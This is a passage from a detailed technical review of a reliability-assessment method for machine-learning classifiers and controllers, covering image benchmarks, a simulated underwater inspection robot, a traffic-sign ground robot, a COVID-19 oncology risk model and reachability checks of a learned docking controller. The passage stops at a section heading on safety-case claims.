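The verifier failed to prove any of the four balls free of errors. This does not show that each ball contains an error, because the envelope is larger than the true set of outputs and may include wrong answers that the network never gives. DeepFool is also not guaranteed to find the nearest error. In the first row it found none within the radius of 0.3, although the estimated error rate is above zero. Dong and colleagues write that DeepFool's results exceed the separation distance in three of the four rows. This is wrong for the normally trained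 MNIST network, where DeepFool's result of 0.3151 is larger than the ball's radius but smaller than the separation distance of 0.369.

The comparison supports Webb and colleagues' case for measuring the proportion of inputs that cause errors. ERAN gives the same result for a ball in which two fifths of the inputs cause errors and for one in which almost none do. The very small rates call for caution, however. A rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ is about one error in 1.7 billion billion random inputs. A computer testing a billion inputs per second would take 54 years on average to find the first error. Multi-level splitting calculates such a rate by multiplying about 18 fractions of one tenth, each of which is an estimate.

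The two rates near 1.9 × 10⁻²² come from different networks and datasets, yet they agree to within 1% and are both almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰. They are probably not measurements. Most likely, the procedure reached the floor at which it stops searching and returned that value instead of zero.

Even a well-estimated rate depends on the assumption that all inputs in a ball are equally likely, which amounts to independent random noise in every pixel. Misleading a network usually requires coordinated changes to many pixels, which independent noise almost never produces. Shadows, blur and changes in lighting do alter neighbouring pixels together, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution inside a ball should ideally reflect such natural variation. A rate of 10⁻¹⁹ calculated without it describes the network's response to only one artificial kind of noise.

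The comparison with DeepFool was repeated across each dataset. Adversarial training raised the average smallest perturbation DeepFool found from 0.1979 to 0.5141 on MNIST and from 0.0318 to 0.3368 on CIFAR-10. Pmi fell by factors of 2.7 and 3.3, respectively, so both measures showed greater robustness. ERAN was left out because verifying so many balls would have taken too much computation.

### Adversarial training and the size of the noise

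On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network has about half the test error of the adversarially trained one (0.0854 against 0.1628), but its pmi is more than three times as high. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces pmi but also lowers accuracy somewhat. Whether a user would benefit from it depends on how noisy the images are in use.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven image collections. Xingyu Zhao, first author on the 2021 workshop paper, also worked on this study. It used 100 random alterations per image to measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correctly classified image keeps its label when randomly altered. Adversarial training mostly produced higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images and widened the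 gap between training and test results. *PRBench* cautiously proposes the "bold hypothesis" that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical value.

Their measure leaves out images that the network misclassifies before any alteration. A reliability estimate has to include those images, and multiplying accuracy by robustness gives an approximate figure for the whole set. This calculation assumes that an image misclassified at the start stays wrong under every alteration. The table shows the result for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10.

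| Training of ResNet-18 | Error on unaltered images | Total error, noise up to 0.03 | Total error, noise up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 7.4% | 41.5% |
| With random noise | 5.8% | 6.7% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 16.2% | 16.5% | 19.0% |

Adversarial training more than halves the total error with noise of up to 0.1, the radius Dong and colleagues used, but more than doubles it with noise of up to 0.03, where training with random noise does best of the three. The ranking of the two Liverpool networks could reverse in the same way at a smaller radius. The separation distance guided the group's choice of radius, but it does not measure how large the disturbances in a camera image will be. An assessor would have to measure those separately.

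The effect of adversarial training also depends on the network. At a radius of 0.1, adversarial training gives ResNet-18 a lower total error than normal training does, but the same calculation for ViT-Large gives about 9% total error after normal training and 14% after adversarial training. ViT-Large is a larger network, a vision transformer with 307 million weights that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned from a pre-trained model.

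A simpler explanation for part of the low CIFAR-10 estimate for adversarial training may be that most of the seeds were training images. The MNIST estimates use as many balls as there are images in the whole collection, which implies that training images served as seeds there. If the group sampled CIFAR-10 in the same way, about five sixths of its seeds were training images. The adversarially trained network gets only 0.13% of the training images wrong, against 16.28% of the test images, so an estimate based mostly on training images will be too low for new ones. This would explain how pmi could be 0.0968 when the test error is 0.1628.

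The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check of the figures Dong and colleagues reported. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 11.2 percentage points between training and test images at a radius of 0.1. The gap makes sense if it covers all images, but not if it measures robustness only among correctly classified images, because adding it to the test figure of 96.6% would then give more than 100%. If it covers all images, total error is about 8% on training images and 19% on test images. With five training images for every test image, the average error is 9.7%, almost exactly the 0.0968 that Dong and colleagues reported. The networks differ, so the close match is partly luck. For normal training, the same calculation gives 39%, while Dong and colleagues reported 0.3152.

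## How was it applied to a simulated underwater vehicle?

Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater inspection to show how a cell-based estimate would be used on a working robot. The image benchmarks could not show this because they involve no mission. In the simulation, an autonomous vehicle follows a series of way-points past offshore equipment such as oil pipelines and wind-farm power cables. It recognises the items it has to inspect, avoids obstacles, and then docks in a cage.

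The group set four requirements related to recognition. The vehicle must identify every item due for inspection, avoid collisions, stay at least a minimum distance from each item it has recognised, and dock safely. If it labels a pipe as a floating ball, it may leave the pipe uninspected or come too close to it, even when navigation and steering work perfectly.

### The vehicle and its detector

The simulated vehicle is a copy of the customised BlueROV2 in the group's laboratory, a small tethered robot whose eight thrusters let it move and turn in any direction. It carries a stereo camera, a sonar, a depth sensor, an inertial sensor and a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed from the echoes of sound pulses. An onboard computer with a graphics processor runs the software.

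Part of that software computes a depth map from each stereo pair of camera images and combines it with the velocity and inertial readings to locate the vehicle and build a three-dimensional map. A planner sets way-points through this map, and a conventional feedback controller drives the thrusters to move the vehicle towards them. An object detector, YOLOv3, draws a box around each object it finds in the same images and names it. The vehicle uses these detections to decide what to inspect, and the planner also receives them. Because the map is built without the detector, it can include an obstacle that the detector misses, but the map alone does not show that an object is a pipe that needs inspecting.

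Dong and colleagues chose YOLOv3, released in 2018, for its speed of up to 100 images per second, because underwater robots have limited computing power and battery capacity. More recent pipe inspection work uses later versions, such as YOLOv8 in *Automated Pipe Defect Identification in Underwater Robot Imagery with Deep Learning* (2026). The detection scores below are therefore dated, but the reliability method does not depend on a particular detector.

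### The simulated tank and pool

The group built its scenes in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and added a second program for underwater dynamics. It ran test missions in a simulated copy of the wave tank at Heriot-Watt University's Ocean Systems Lab, built to the tank's real dimensions. The training images came from a larger simulated pool, so that the detector would not just learn what the tank looks like. The pool also left more room between objects and allowed more varied scenes.

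Six objects lie in the water: the docking cage, a pipe, an oil barrel, a floating ball, a gas tank and a gas canister. A configuration file sets the vehicle's route, and random noise makes the images differ each time a mission is repeated.

Testers usually score detectors by average precision. For each class, they rank the detections by confidence and work down the list, tracking the share of detections that are right and the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarises these two shares as a number between 0 and 1, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision. A detection counts as right only if the label is correct and the box overlaps the true box enough. Testers measure the overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

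The journal version does not state the required overlap. The study's December 2021 preprint, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, lists the same scores for the normally trained detector under a required overlap of 0.5, and adds scores for a stricter 0.75.

| Object (test images) | Normal training, overlap 0.5 | Normal training, overlap 0.75 | Adversarial training |
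|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.725 | 0.914 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.425 | 0.883 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.603 | 0.843 |
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.768 | 0.938 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.579 | 0.830 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.337 | 0.715 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.573 | 0.854 |

A box of the right size passes the 0.5 threshold if it is off to one side by up to a third of its width, but at 0.75 it can be off by only a seventh. The cage's score falls from 0.911 at 0.5 to 0.337 at 0.75, so the detector usually recognises the cage but often locates it inaccurately.

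Adversarial training lowers the mean by 0.063, and the docking cage accounts for about half of that decrease. Pmi pools all six objects. On a mission spent mostly among pipes, a sharp rise in errors on the cage would therefore barely change Pmi, even though every mission ends at the cage.

Both detectors score slightly higher on test images than on training images (0.917 against 0.906 after normal training, and 0.854 against 0.847 after adversarial training). The test images must therefore have looked much like the training images, which is easy to achieve in a simulator that draws the same six computer models every time. Real objects would vary more in appearance, because barrels rust and sand covers pipes.

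### From a detector to a classifier

A cell-based model needs one prediction and one true label per input, but YOLOv3 returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and the list can be empty. To get one true label per image, Dong and colleagues discarded every image that contained more than one labelled object. They mention that such images could instead be kept and given the label of the dominant object, such as the one with the largest box or the highest priority.

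They do not explain how they reduced the detector's list to one answer, or whether an empty list counted as an error. When an object is small and far away, a detector may well miss it rather than mislabel it. The number of misses also depends on how confident a detection must be before the vehicle acts on it. *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026), which describes a newer system for the BlueROV2, sets that threshold at 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the same network can have a different pmi at each setting.

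### The estimate

The rest of the procedure follows the sampled version of the method. Each image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 196,608 values. A variational auto-encoder compresses these to eight numbers, half as many as the group used for CIFAR-10, even though the underwater images hold 64 times as many values.

The decoder then rebuilt each image, which served as the centre of a norm ball. The group set the radius at 0.06, below its estimate of the separation distance. This radius lets each colour value change by up to about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The group calculated pmi and the equal-weight average from k sampled balls for both the normally trained and the adversarially trained detectors.

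Dong and colleagues plotted the results as curves against k but gave no numerical values, in the text or in a table, for pmi, its upper bound or the equal-weight average. They report that adversarial training reduced pmi and that the operational profile was relatively flat, as on CIFAR-10. An assessor can therefore rank the two detectors but has no stated error rate to compare with a safety requirement.

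A flat profile also means that the case barely tested the weighting by use. It limits the harm from the double weighting found on the benchmarks too, since applying nearly equal weights twice changes little. A real inspection would produce an uneven profile, because a vehicle surveying a pipeline would see pipe for most of the mission and the docking cage only at the end.

Another difficulty is that the auto-encoder does not reproduce images exactly. Its reconstruction loss on test images is 0.0030. If that is the mean squared error per value on a scale from 0 to 1, as its size suggests, a rebuilt image typically differs from the original by 0.055 per value. The original lies inside the ball only if none of its 196,608 values differs by more than 0.06. Some values will almost certainly exceed that limit, so most balls do not contain the camera image they represent. The estimate then describes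 how the detector handles smoothed copies of camera images with noise added.

Dong and colleagues observe that the rebuilt images keep the objects' essential features and blur the less important background. That may be true of an object that fills much of the frame, but a distant object covers only a few pixels, and an eight-number code could easily lose it along with the background.

Test error gave a rough check on pmi for the benchmarks, but mean average precision cannot do the same because it combines labels, boxes and confidence rankings. A score of 0.917 therefore does not mean that the detector gets 8.3% of objects wrong.

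A simulator offers a better check, because it generates each image from known contents and can label any number of new images without human help. The group could have run new missions, counted the wrong labels in 100,000 images and compared the error rate with the cell-based estimate. At 100 images per second, the detector would need about 17 minutes, plus the time to render the images. If the true pmi were 0.01, the count would estimate it to within about 0.0006 with 95% confidence. Dong and colleagues report no such comparison for the underwater vehicle.

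### What counts as one demand

Pmi is a probability per input, so its meaning depends on what counts as an input. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, and a detector that misreads one will probably misread the next. Dong and colleagues therefore count as an input, or demand, only the frame that captures an object's "birth", the moment it first appears in view, for example when it covers more than a set number of pixels. They argue that these frames can be treated as independent.

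The risk implied by a given pmi depends on whether an input is defined as a frame or as the first appearance of an object. At 15 frames per second, the camera rate in *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots*, a 20-minute mission produces 18,000 frames. If the vehicle passes 12 objects, a pmi of 0.001 means 18 errors per mission when counted per frame, but about one error in 83 missions when counted per first appearance.

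First appearances are also closer to independent than consecutive frames, but all the objects on one mission are seen through the same camera and the same water, so a dirty lens or cloudy water can cause several misidentifications on the same mission. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. If there are 100 missions with six objects each, and errors within a mission have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 demands provide only as much information as 300 independent ones.

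Repeating a route adds to the problem. A vehicle that follows the same way-points past the same objects first sees each one from almost the same place every time. Random noise alters the details, but hundreds of missions may still yield only a few basic views. The average over those views may be correct for that route, but the upper bound will be too low for other routes.

The group may not have applied its own definition when it calculated the estimate. The definition appears in an appendix on safety arguments, but the group describes only one selection step in its account of the calculation, removing images with several objects. If every remaining frame could become a seed, an object in view for 200 frames was counted 200 times, mostly at close range, where recognition is easier. Suppose the detector mislabels that object in 20% of the first 20 frames and 1% of the other 180. Its error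 rate is then 2.9% over all frames but 20% when the object first appears.

Removing images with several objects biases the profile in a similar direction, because objects close together can hide one another or share a box. If three images in ten show several objects, and the error rate is 0.05 for those and 0.01 for the rest, the overall pmi is 0.022, more than twice the rate for single-object images. Crowded views are also likely to be more common in the wave tank than in the larger training pool, where the objects had more space.

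Defining a demand as the appearance of an object also excludes empty water. If the detector reports a pipe where there is none, pmi does not count the error, even though the false report could send the vehicle off course.

*Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* tests a YOLO detector on 1,067 labelled images of a BlueROV2 in real water. It uses separate recordings for training, validation and testing, which is a useful precaution because it prevents near-copies of training images from raising the test score. However, this does not make the frames within a recording independent, and 1,067 consecutive frames at 15 per second would cover only 71 seconds.

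### Localisation, timing and tracking

Dong and colleagues divide object detection into four functions: naming an object when it first appears, placing a box around it, doing both soon enough, and tracking the object afterwards. They assessed only the first and left the other three to future work. In the 2021 workshop slides, Zhao had already listed wrong boxes and wrong labels as separate failures and noted that each function needs its own reliability model.

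The detector could classify the docking cage correctly every time it first appears but place the bounding box too far to one side for the vehicle to use. That error would not add to pmi. An assessor can calculate an upper bound on the probability that at least one of the four functions fails by adding their failure probabilities, but pmi is only one of those four probabilities.

If the vehicle can wait five frames before it acts, a wrong first label does no harm as long as a later frame corrects it. With an error rate of 0.05 and independent frames, the chance of five errors in a row would be about three in ten million. However, consecutive frames are so alike that the true chance could be close to 0.05. Estimating it would require measuring how often errors persist, which a pmi calculated only at first appearance does not measure.

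### What a simulated pmi leaves unproved

The simulator's designers determined the operational profile by choosing the routes, the objects and the noise. The detector was a real neural network, but the images it processed were simulated. The reliability estimate may therefore be accurate for the simulated tank but wrong for any real body of water.

Real underwater images vary in ways that are hard to simulate. Marnet's 2025 thesis on models trained on synthetic data describes two collections of pipeline images. The one recorded in very shallow water shows rays of sunlight and pipes partly hidden by sediment, while the one from deeper water is darker, with much of the pipe under sand. In *DREAM* (2025), a BlueROV2 surveying an indoor tank only 12 feet across still faced slow cross-currents, drag from its tether and surface reflections that intermittently degraded the camera image. Currents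 and tether drag also change the vehicle's path, and therefore the angles from which it sees each object, so they affect the operational profile as well as the images.

Dong and colleagues consider the general role of simulation in certification outside the scope of their work, but they argue that simulation is necessary, provided that its realism can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and at least some real-world testing validates it. They also expect the trained detector to transfer easily to the real vehicle and the experiments to be reproducible in a real tank.

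These conditions are reasonable, but the underwater study does not meet the last one because it includes no images from real water. It also does not compare simulated images with real ones to show that the simulator is realistic. The journal version adds a physical ground robot and a clinical model, which show that the method runs on real data but cannot validate a simulation of water.

A modest amount of real testing could expose a badly unrealistic simulator, though it could not confirm a very small pmi. If simulation gave a pmi of 0.01, an assessor would expect about three errors in 300 independent first appearances in a real tank. Ten or more errors would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand, so they would be strong evidence that the simulated figure was too low.

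Collisions are a stronger reason to simulate, since few owners will let a vehicle hit a pipeline to measure its collision rate. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) tested a BlueROV2 in a real harbour in Marseille but used simulated obstacles to protect the hardware. Collision risk is not a reason to simulate recognition tests, because a camera can record a real barrel from a safe distance and a person can label the images later.

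### The planned trials in real water

In the journal version, the group planned to repeat the study in a physical wave tank, where it could generate waves and change the lighting. None of the five publications listed on the University of Liverpool's project page reports the demonstrations planned on a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon, and no pmi for the detector in real water appears to have been published.

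In a later paper from the project, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a real BlueROV2 in a water tank. They estimated the probability that a learned docking controller would crash from a random starting position. They used data from the tank to build a virtual environment for studying crashes, and started the real vehicle only from positions they had already verified as safe. The vehicle located the docking cage by a QR code, so the trial did not test whether a detector could recognise the cage.

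## What happened with a ground robot, a clinical model and a learned controller?

The underwater study used only simulated images. In the same paper, Dong and colleagues reported two shorter studies on real data, one of a ground robot that recognises traffic signs and one of a medical model that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Members of the group then moved from classifiers to control and estimated how often a learned docking controller would crash. They applied the method unchanged to the ground robot but had to redefine most parts of the method for the controller.

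### A ground robot and five traffic signs

The robot was a customised Jackal, a small four-wheeled research vehicle. As in the underwater study, the group trained the YOLOv3 detector twice on the same data, once normally and once adversarially. The table gives the average precision for each sign.

| Sign | Normal training, test images | Adversarial training, training images | Adversarial training, test images |
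|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.769 | 0.791 |
| Park | 0.982 | 0.845 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.814 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training lowered the mean test score from 0.988 to 0.801, a drop about three times as large as the one in the underwater study. Half of the drop came from the one-way sign, while the score for the cross sign hardly changed.

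Dong and colleagues plot pmi and the equal-weight average against the number of balls sampled, but give no values for either. They report that the estimates settled as the sample grew and that pmi differed from the equal-weight average. Adversarial training had lowered pmi in their earlier experiments on images, but based on the Jackal curves, they warn that adversarial training "may potentially harm the reliability" of a model when the loss of accuracy is too large.

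A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the normally trained detector labels 99% of clean images correctly, and noise within the balls makes 10% of those answers wrong. It then labels 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, of noisy images correctly. Suppose the adversarially trained detector labels only 80% of clean images correctly, but noise makes just 1% of those answers wrong. It then labels 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%, of noisy images correctly. Adversarial training has made the detector much more robust but nearly doubled its pmi, from 0.109 to 0.208. It would have lowered pmi only if noise had made more than 20% of the normally trained detector's correct answers wrong. On CIFAR-10, where adversarial training did lower pmi, the same calculation gives a share of about 25%.

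The adversarially trained detector scores 0.540 for the one-way sign on the training images and 0.520 on the test images, so it never learned to recognise that sign well. This suggests a more basic fault than the one Dong and colleagues describe, a poor trade-off between robustness and generalisation (the ability to handle new data). In the benchmark experiments, the group replaced all the original training images with altered ones. If it did the same here, the detector never saw a clean sign during training, and adding some clean images might have recovered much of the loss.

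The harm also depends on the route. If half the signs on a route are one-way signs and the other four kinds are equally common, the weighted average of the adversarially trained detector's test scores is 0.70. If half are cross signs, it is 0.87. These scores measure average precision, not error rate, but the difference shows why the choice between the two detectors depends on the operational profile. Dong and colleagues do not say how often the robot met each sign.

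The group did not compare pmi with the errors the detector made on a new drive, so the study does not show that the figure was accurate. The auto-encoder also reproduced these images less faithfully than the underwater ones, with a reconstruction loss on training images of 0.0113, against 0.0026 underwater. If both are mean squared errors, a reconstructed image typically differs from the original by about 0.11 per colour value, roughly twice the underwater difference.

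### A clinical model

CORONET is an online tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit a patient with cancer who comes to hospital with COVID-19. *Establishment of CORONET, COVID-19 Risk in Oncology Evaluation Tool* describes how Lee, Wysocki and colleagues built it from the records of 920 patients. A random forest turns ten facts about the patient, including age, blood counts and a standard score for acute illness, into a severity score from 0 to 3. The tool recommends admission at a score of 1.0 or above and uses 2.3 as the cut-off for predicting death.

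Dong and colleagues describe the model they assessed as a decision tree with 11 inputs and three outputs. Two cut-offs also divide the published tool's score into three classes, but that tool is a different type of model with a different number of inputs, so Dong and colleagues may have assessed a different version.

In one experiment they enlarged the norm balls around the data points, and pmi rose with the radius, as they had expected. A tree's output changes abruptly when an input crosses a threshold. If a patient's value lies 0.03 below a threshold, a ball of radius 0.02 does not reach it, so the output is the same throughout the ball. At a radius of 0.05, 20% of the values in the ball lie beyond the threshold, and at 0.1, 35% do.

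In another experiment, Dong and colleagues compared their estimate with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random inputs and counts the errors. With 100,000 samples, the two estimates agreed. The researchers add that their method finds rare errors much more easily when the radius is tiny.

The agreement supports the sampling procedure under the assumed noise, at least where errors are common enough to count. It is weaker evidence for rare errors, which are the reason for using multi-level splitting. If the true rate were one in a million, 100,000 plain samples would contain no errors about nine times in ten. The comparison also does not test the assumptions behind both calculations. If both used the same labels, weights and uniform noise, a mistake in any of these would shift both estimates together.

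The mention of rare errors raises a doubt about the labels. As the radius approaches zero, each ball shrinks to its seed, and pmi should approach the model's ordinary error rate on patients. In the development data, the published tool's advice differed from what happened for about 20% of patients. It recommended admission for 85% of those who stayed in hospital for at least a day and for 44% of those who went home sooner. If errors became rare at tiny radii, the seeds' labels may have come from the model's own answers, or from training cases that the tree had fitted almost perfectly. In either case, the estimate would show how stable the model's answers are but give little evidence about whether they are right for new patients.

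Lee and colleagues also tested the tool on 282 patients from outside the development data. They measured the probability that the score ranks a patient with a given outcome above a patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For admission, need for oxygen and death, this probability fell from between 0.79 and 0.85 in the development data to about 0.69 or 0.70. It also varied by country. For death, it was 0.94 in Spain and 0.71 in France, though missing data may explain part of the variation. A pmi calculated from one country's patients could therefore be badly wrong in another.

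Lee and colleagues set the admission cut-off low because sending home a patient who will need oxygen is worse than admitting one who will not. In the outside test, the tool recommended admission for 94% of the patients who later needed oxygen, but also for about 69% of those who went home within a day. A single pmi would count both kinds of error equally. In the development data, the rate of dangerous errors, where a patient needed oxygen or died although the tool had not recommended admission, was 3% (28 of 920 patients), compared with 20% for all disagreements about admission.

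The assumption that all inputs in a small region share a true label is plausible for photographs of a pipe. It can fail for a prognosis, because the outcome has not happened yet and two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes. Clinical experts examined the 28 missed patients and found no obvious feature that could have revealed the danger. If the inputs do not determine the outcome, no separation distance exists, and even the best possible model has an error rate above zero.

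The outcome for a given set of inputs can also change over time. According to CORONET's *COVID-19 Risk in ONcology Evaluation Tool* page, the model does not account for new treatments, which may alter the course of the disease. With a new drug, a patient who would have needed oxygen could go home instead, even though the inputs are the same. Updating the operational profile would not correct this, because the true labels have changed as well.

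The noise assumption also fits medical data poorly. The published inputs include the neutrophil count, the lymphocyte count and the ratio of the two. Changing each independently produces values that no patient could have, because the ratio no longer matches the counts. The number of other illnesses is a whole number, so it cannot vary by a small fraction. A more realistic test would vary each measurement by its known laboratory error and then recalculate the ratio.

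### From a wrong label to a crash

One poor steering command from a controller may do no harm, whereas a wrong label from a classifier is an error on its own. Each command also affects the next sensor readings, so the commands in a single run cannot be treated as independent demands.

Dong, Zhao and Huang had already studied a small ground robot in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2021). The robot's controller learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The researchers sorted each moment of the robot's runs by its distance to the nearest obstacle: more than three metres, two to three metres, and so on down to an unrecoverable failure. They counted how often the robot moved from one level to another, then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of sequences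 of events, to find how likely it was to fail or recover. This approach assumes that the next level depends only on the present one. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall counts as being in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it.

Dong and colleagues released their study of the docking controller as a preprint in 2022, and a journal accepted the revised version in January 2024. They kept the vehicle's full state, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and adapted the cell-based method. They matched the parts as follows.

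| Part of the method | Image classifier | Docking controller |
|---|---|---|
| One demand | One image | One starting state |
| Quantity estimated | Probability of a wrong label per image | Probability of a crash per starting state |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of image occurs | How often the vehicle starts from each state |
| Region | All images within a fixed distance of a seed | All true states that fit a noisy sensor reading |
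| Correct behaviour | The seed's label | No collision |
| Local test | Share of sampled inputs with a wrong label | Whether any path from the region could lead to a collision |

The new kind of region avoids two difficulties of the classifier version. An assessor can set its size from sensor accuracy instead of a separation distance. The controller also needs no true labels, because the positions of a vehicle and a docking cage determine whether they have collided. Nobody has to guess the right answer in an empty cell.

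Under this definition of failure, however, a vehicle that never moves would get a perfect score because it never crashes. The 2021 study gives a similar example of a robot that drives in circles, which is safe but unacceptable.

### Reachability analysis as the local test

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a given set of starting states. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, explain that simulated runs cannot provide such a guarantee, because they test only some of the starting states. The analysis proceeds in steps:

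1. Take all the states the vehicle might be in at the start.
2. Calculate limits on the commands the network could give for those states.
3. Use a mathematical model of the vehicle to find every state it could reach under those commands before the next command.
4. Check whether any of the positions touches the cage or another obstacle.
5. Repeat from the new set of states until the run ends.

Exact sets are generally impossible to compute for such systems, so the analysis uses larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger sets never touch an obstacle, every run from the starting region is safe, provided the model of the vehicle is correct. If they do, the controller may be dangerous, or the sets may be too large.

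The sets can grow very quickly. Suppose a vehicle is between 0 and 1 metre from its target and the controller always halves the distance. After one command, it is between 0 and 0.5 metres away. A crude calculation that treats the position and the command separately adds a position anywhere from 0 to 1 to a movement anywhere from −0.5 to 0, giving a range of −0.5 to 1. Each command halves the true range but widens the calculated one by half, so after ten commands the true range is about a millimetre wide and the calculated one is about 58 metres wide.

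*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reduced this growth with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example, the Taylor model would express the movement as minus half the position, and the calculated range would be correct. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU has no ordinary Taylor expansion at zero, where it bends, so the POLAR tool approximates it with another kind of polynomial, the Bernstein polynomial, and adds the approximation error to the interval.

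Dong and colleagues used a Bernstein polynomial only for units whose possible inputs include both negative and positive values. The other units need no approximation, because their output is exactly zero if every possible input is negative and equals the input if every possible input is positive. In their experiments most units were inactive, with outputs of zero, so skipping the approximation saved much of the computation and kept the calculated sets smaller.

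In a test with 500 samples on one processor core, the average computing time fell from 128.53 seconds to 6.71 seconds, a factor of 19. The gain depends on the network. Wang and colleagues, who include POLAR's original developers, used the same three cases and a tighter approximation around zero in POLAR's successor. In one of their examples, the time fell from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds, a factor of about four. Their benchmarks have at most 12 state variables, so the technique is much better suited to a controller that receives a position and speed than to one that receives a camera image with 196,608 values.

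### Weighting the local results

Dong and colleagues combined the local results with the same kind of weighted sum as before:

probability of failure = Σᵢ G(Cᵢ) (1 − Prᵢ).

Cᵢ is one region of starting states, G(Cᵢ) is its weight under the operational profile, and Prᵢ is the probability that a run from that region is safe. The paper calls the sum "reliability", although a higher value means more crashes. Reachability analysis either proves a region safe or does not, so Prᵢ is 1 for a region it proves safe and 0 for any other. The sum is then the share of starting states for which the analysis found no proof of safety.

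Suppose 60% of runs start in region A, 30% in region B and 10% in region C. The reachability analysis proves A and B safe but cannot prove C safe, so its figure is 0.1. If only 8% of the runs from C crash in simulation, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.008. The reachability figure is 12.5 times as high because it counts every run from C as a crash.

Dong and colleagues define G as a density and apply it to a sample of starting states. If they drew that sample from the operational profile, the sum has the same double weighting as the image estimates.

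### Results in simulation and on the vehicle

The group collected data in a real water tank and assessed 500 starting states. The estimate stabilized as the number of states grew. It was more pessimistic than the Monte Carlo estimate, as it should be if both use the same starting states and vehicle model. With the original POLAR algorithm, the calculated sets grew so fast that almost every starting region appeared unsafe, and the group left those results out.

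Dong and colleagues plot the reliability estimates but give no numerical values in the text. They describe the controller's reliability as low and attribute this to its training, which rewarded fast docking and ignored safety. Oversized regions in the analysis could also have contributed. In what they call corner cases, the calculated region expanded rapidly and touched the docking cage even though the vehicle was not at the region's edge. Monte Carlo sampling is unaffected by such growth, so numerical values for both estimates would show how much of the low result came from the controller and how much from the analysis.

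Each local proof covers a whole region, but the 500 regions do not cover every possible starting state. The group acknowledges that it sampled because computing power was limited, so the overall figure is still a statistical estimate. If the group had drawn all 500 regions at random from the operational profile and proved each one safe, an assessor could say with 95% confidence only that the unproved share was below 0.6%.

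The group checked the operational profile by comparing the estimated distribution after every 50 additional starts. The changes approached zero, so more starts of the same kind would have made little difference. Because the group chose how to vary the starting points in the tank, this check does not show that vehicles in service will start from the same places.

In the run the group shows on the real BlueROV2, the region the vehicle could reach next never touched the virtual model of the cage. The trial was a useful check on the model of the vehicle, because a crash would have exposed an error in it. The trial could not measure the crash probability, because the group used only verified starting points, which excluded the starts most likely to lead to a crash.

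The main drawback of the approach is that it needs a vehicle model. The authors state that the analysis requires complete information about the vehicle and its environment. If the equations leave out a current or the tether's drag, the guarantee holds for the modelled vehicle but may fail for the real one.

An assessor without such a model can count failures instead. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) treats the controller as a black box and runs it many times, with noise added to its sensor readings and commands. A run fails if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a vehicle that never moves would fail every time. An exact statistical formula then gives an upper bound on the failure probability. For example, 45 independent runs without a failure put it below 5% at 90% confidence. The test does not prove anything about starting states between those it tried,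 and the result applies only to the kind of noise used.

### What carried over

The group kept the weighted sum and the idea of an operational profile in every application. For the Jackal, it also kept the norm balls, the seed labels and the sampled error rates. It kept the idea of a fixed true label for CORONET too, although a patient's outcome does not fit that idea. The controller required a new demand, kind of region, definition of failure and local test.

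These changes also altered what the result means. The Jackal's pmi is an estimate that may be too high or too low. If the weights are correct and the vehicle model is accurate, the controller's figure is an estimate of an upper limit on the crash probability, and much of it may come from starts that are safe but have not been proved safe. A pmi of 0.01 and a controller figure of 0.01 would therefore not mean that the two components are equally reliable.

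## How was the estimate placed in a safety case?

An estimate of pmi helps the person approving a mission only if someone has worked out how low pmi needs to be. Engineers do this as part of a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by a rigorous body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Zhao and colleagues set out a template for such a case in the December 2021 preprint of the underwater study, and Dong and colleagues kept it in the journal version. Engineers using the template work down from a limit on accidents to a limit on pmi through hazard analysis. They also work up, using the estimated pmi to support a claim about the classifier, which in turn supports claims about the detector and the vehicle.

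### Claims, arguments and evidence

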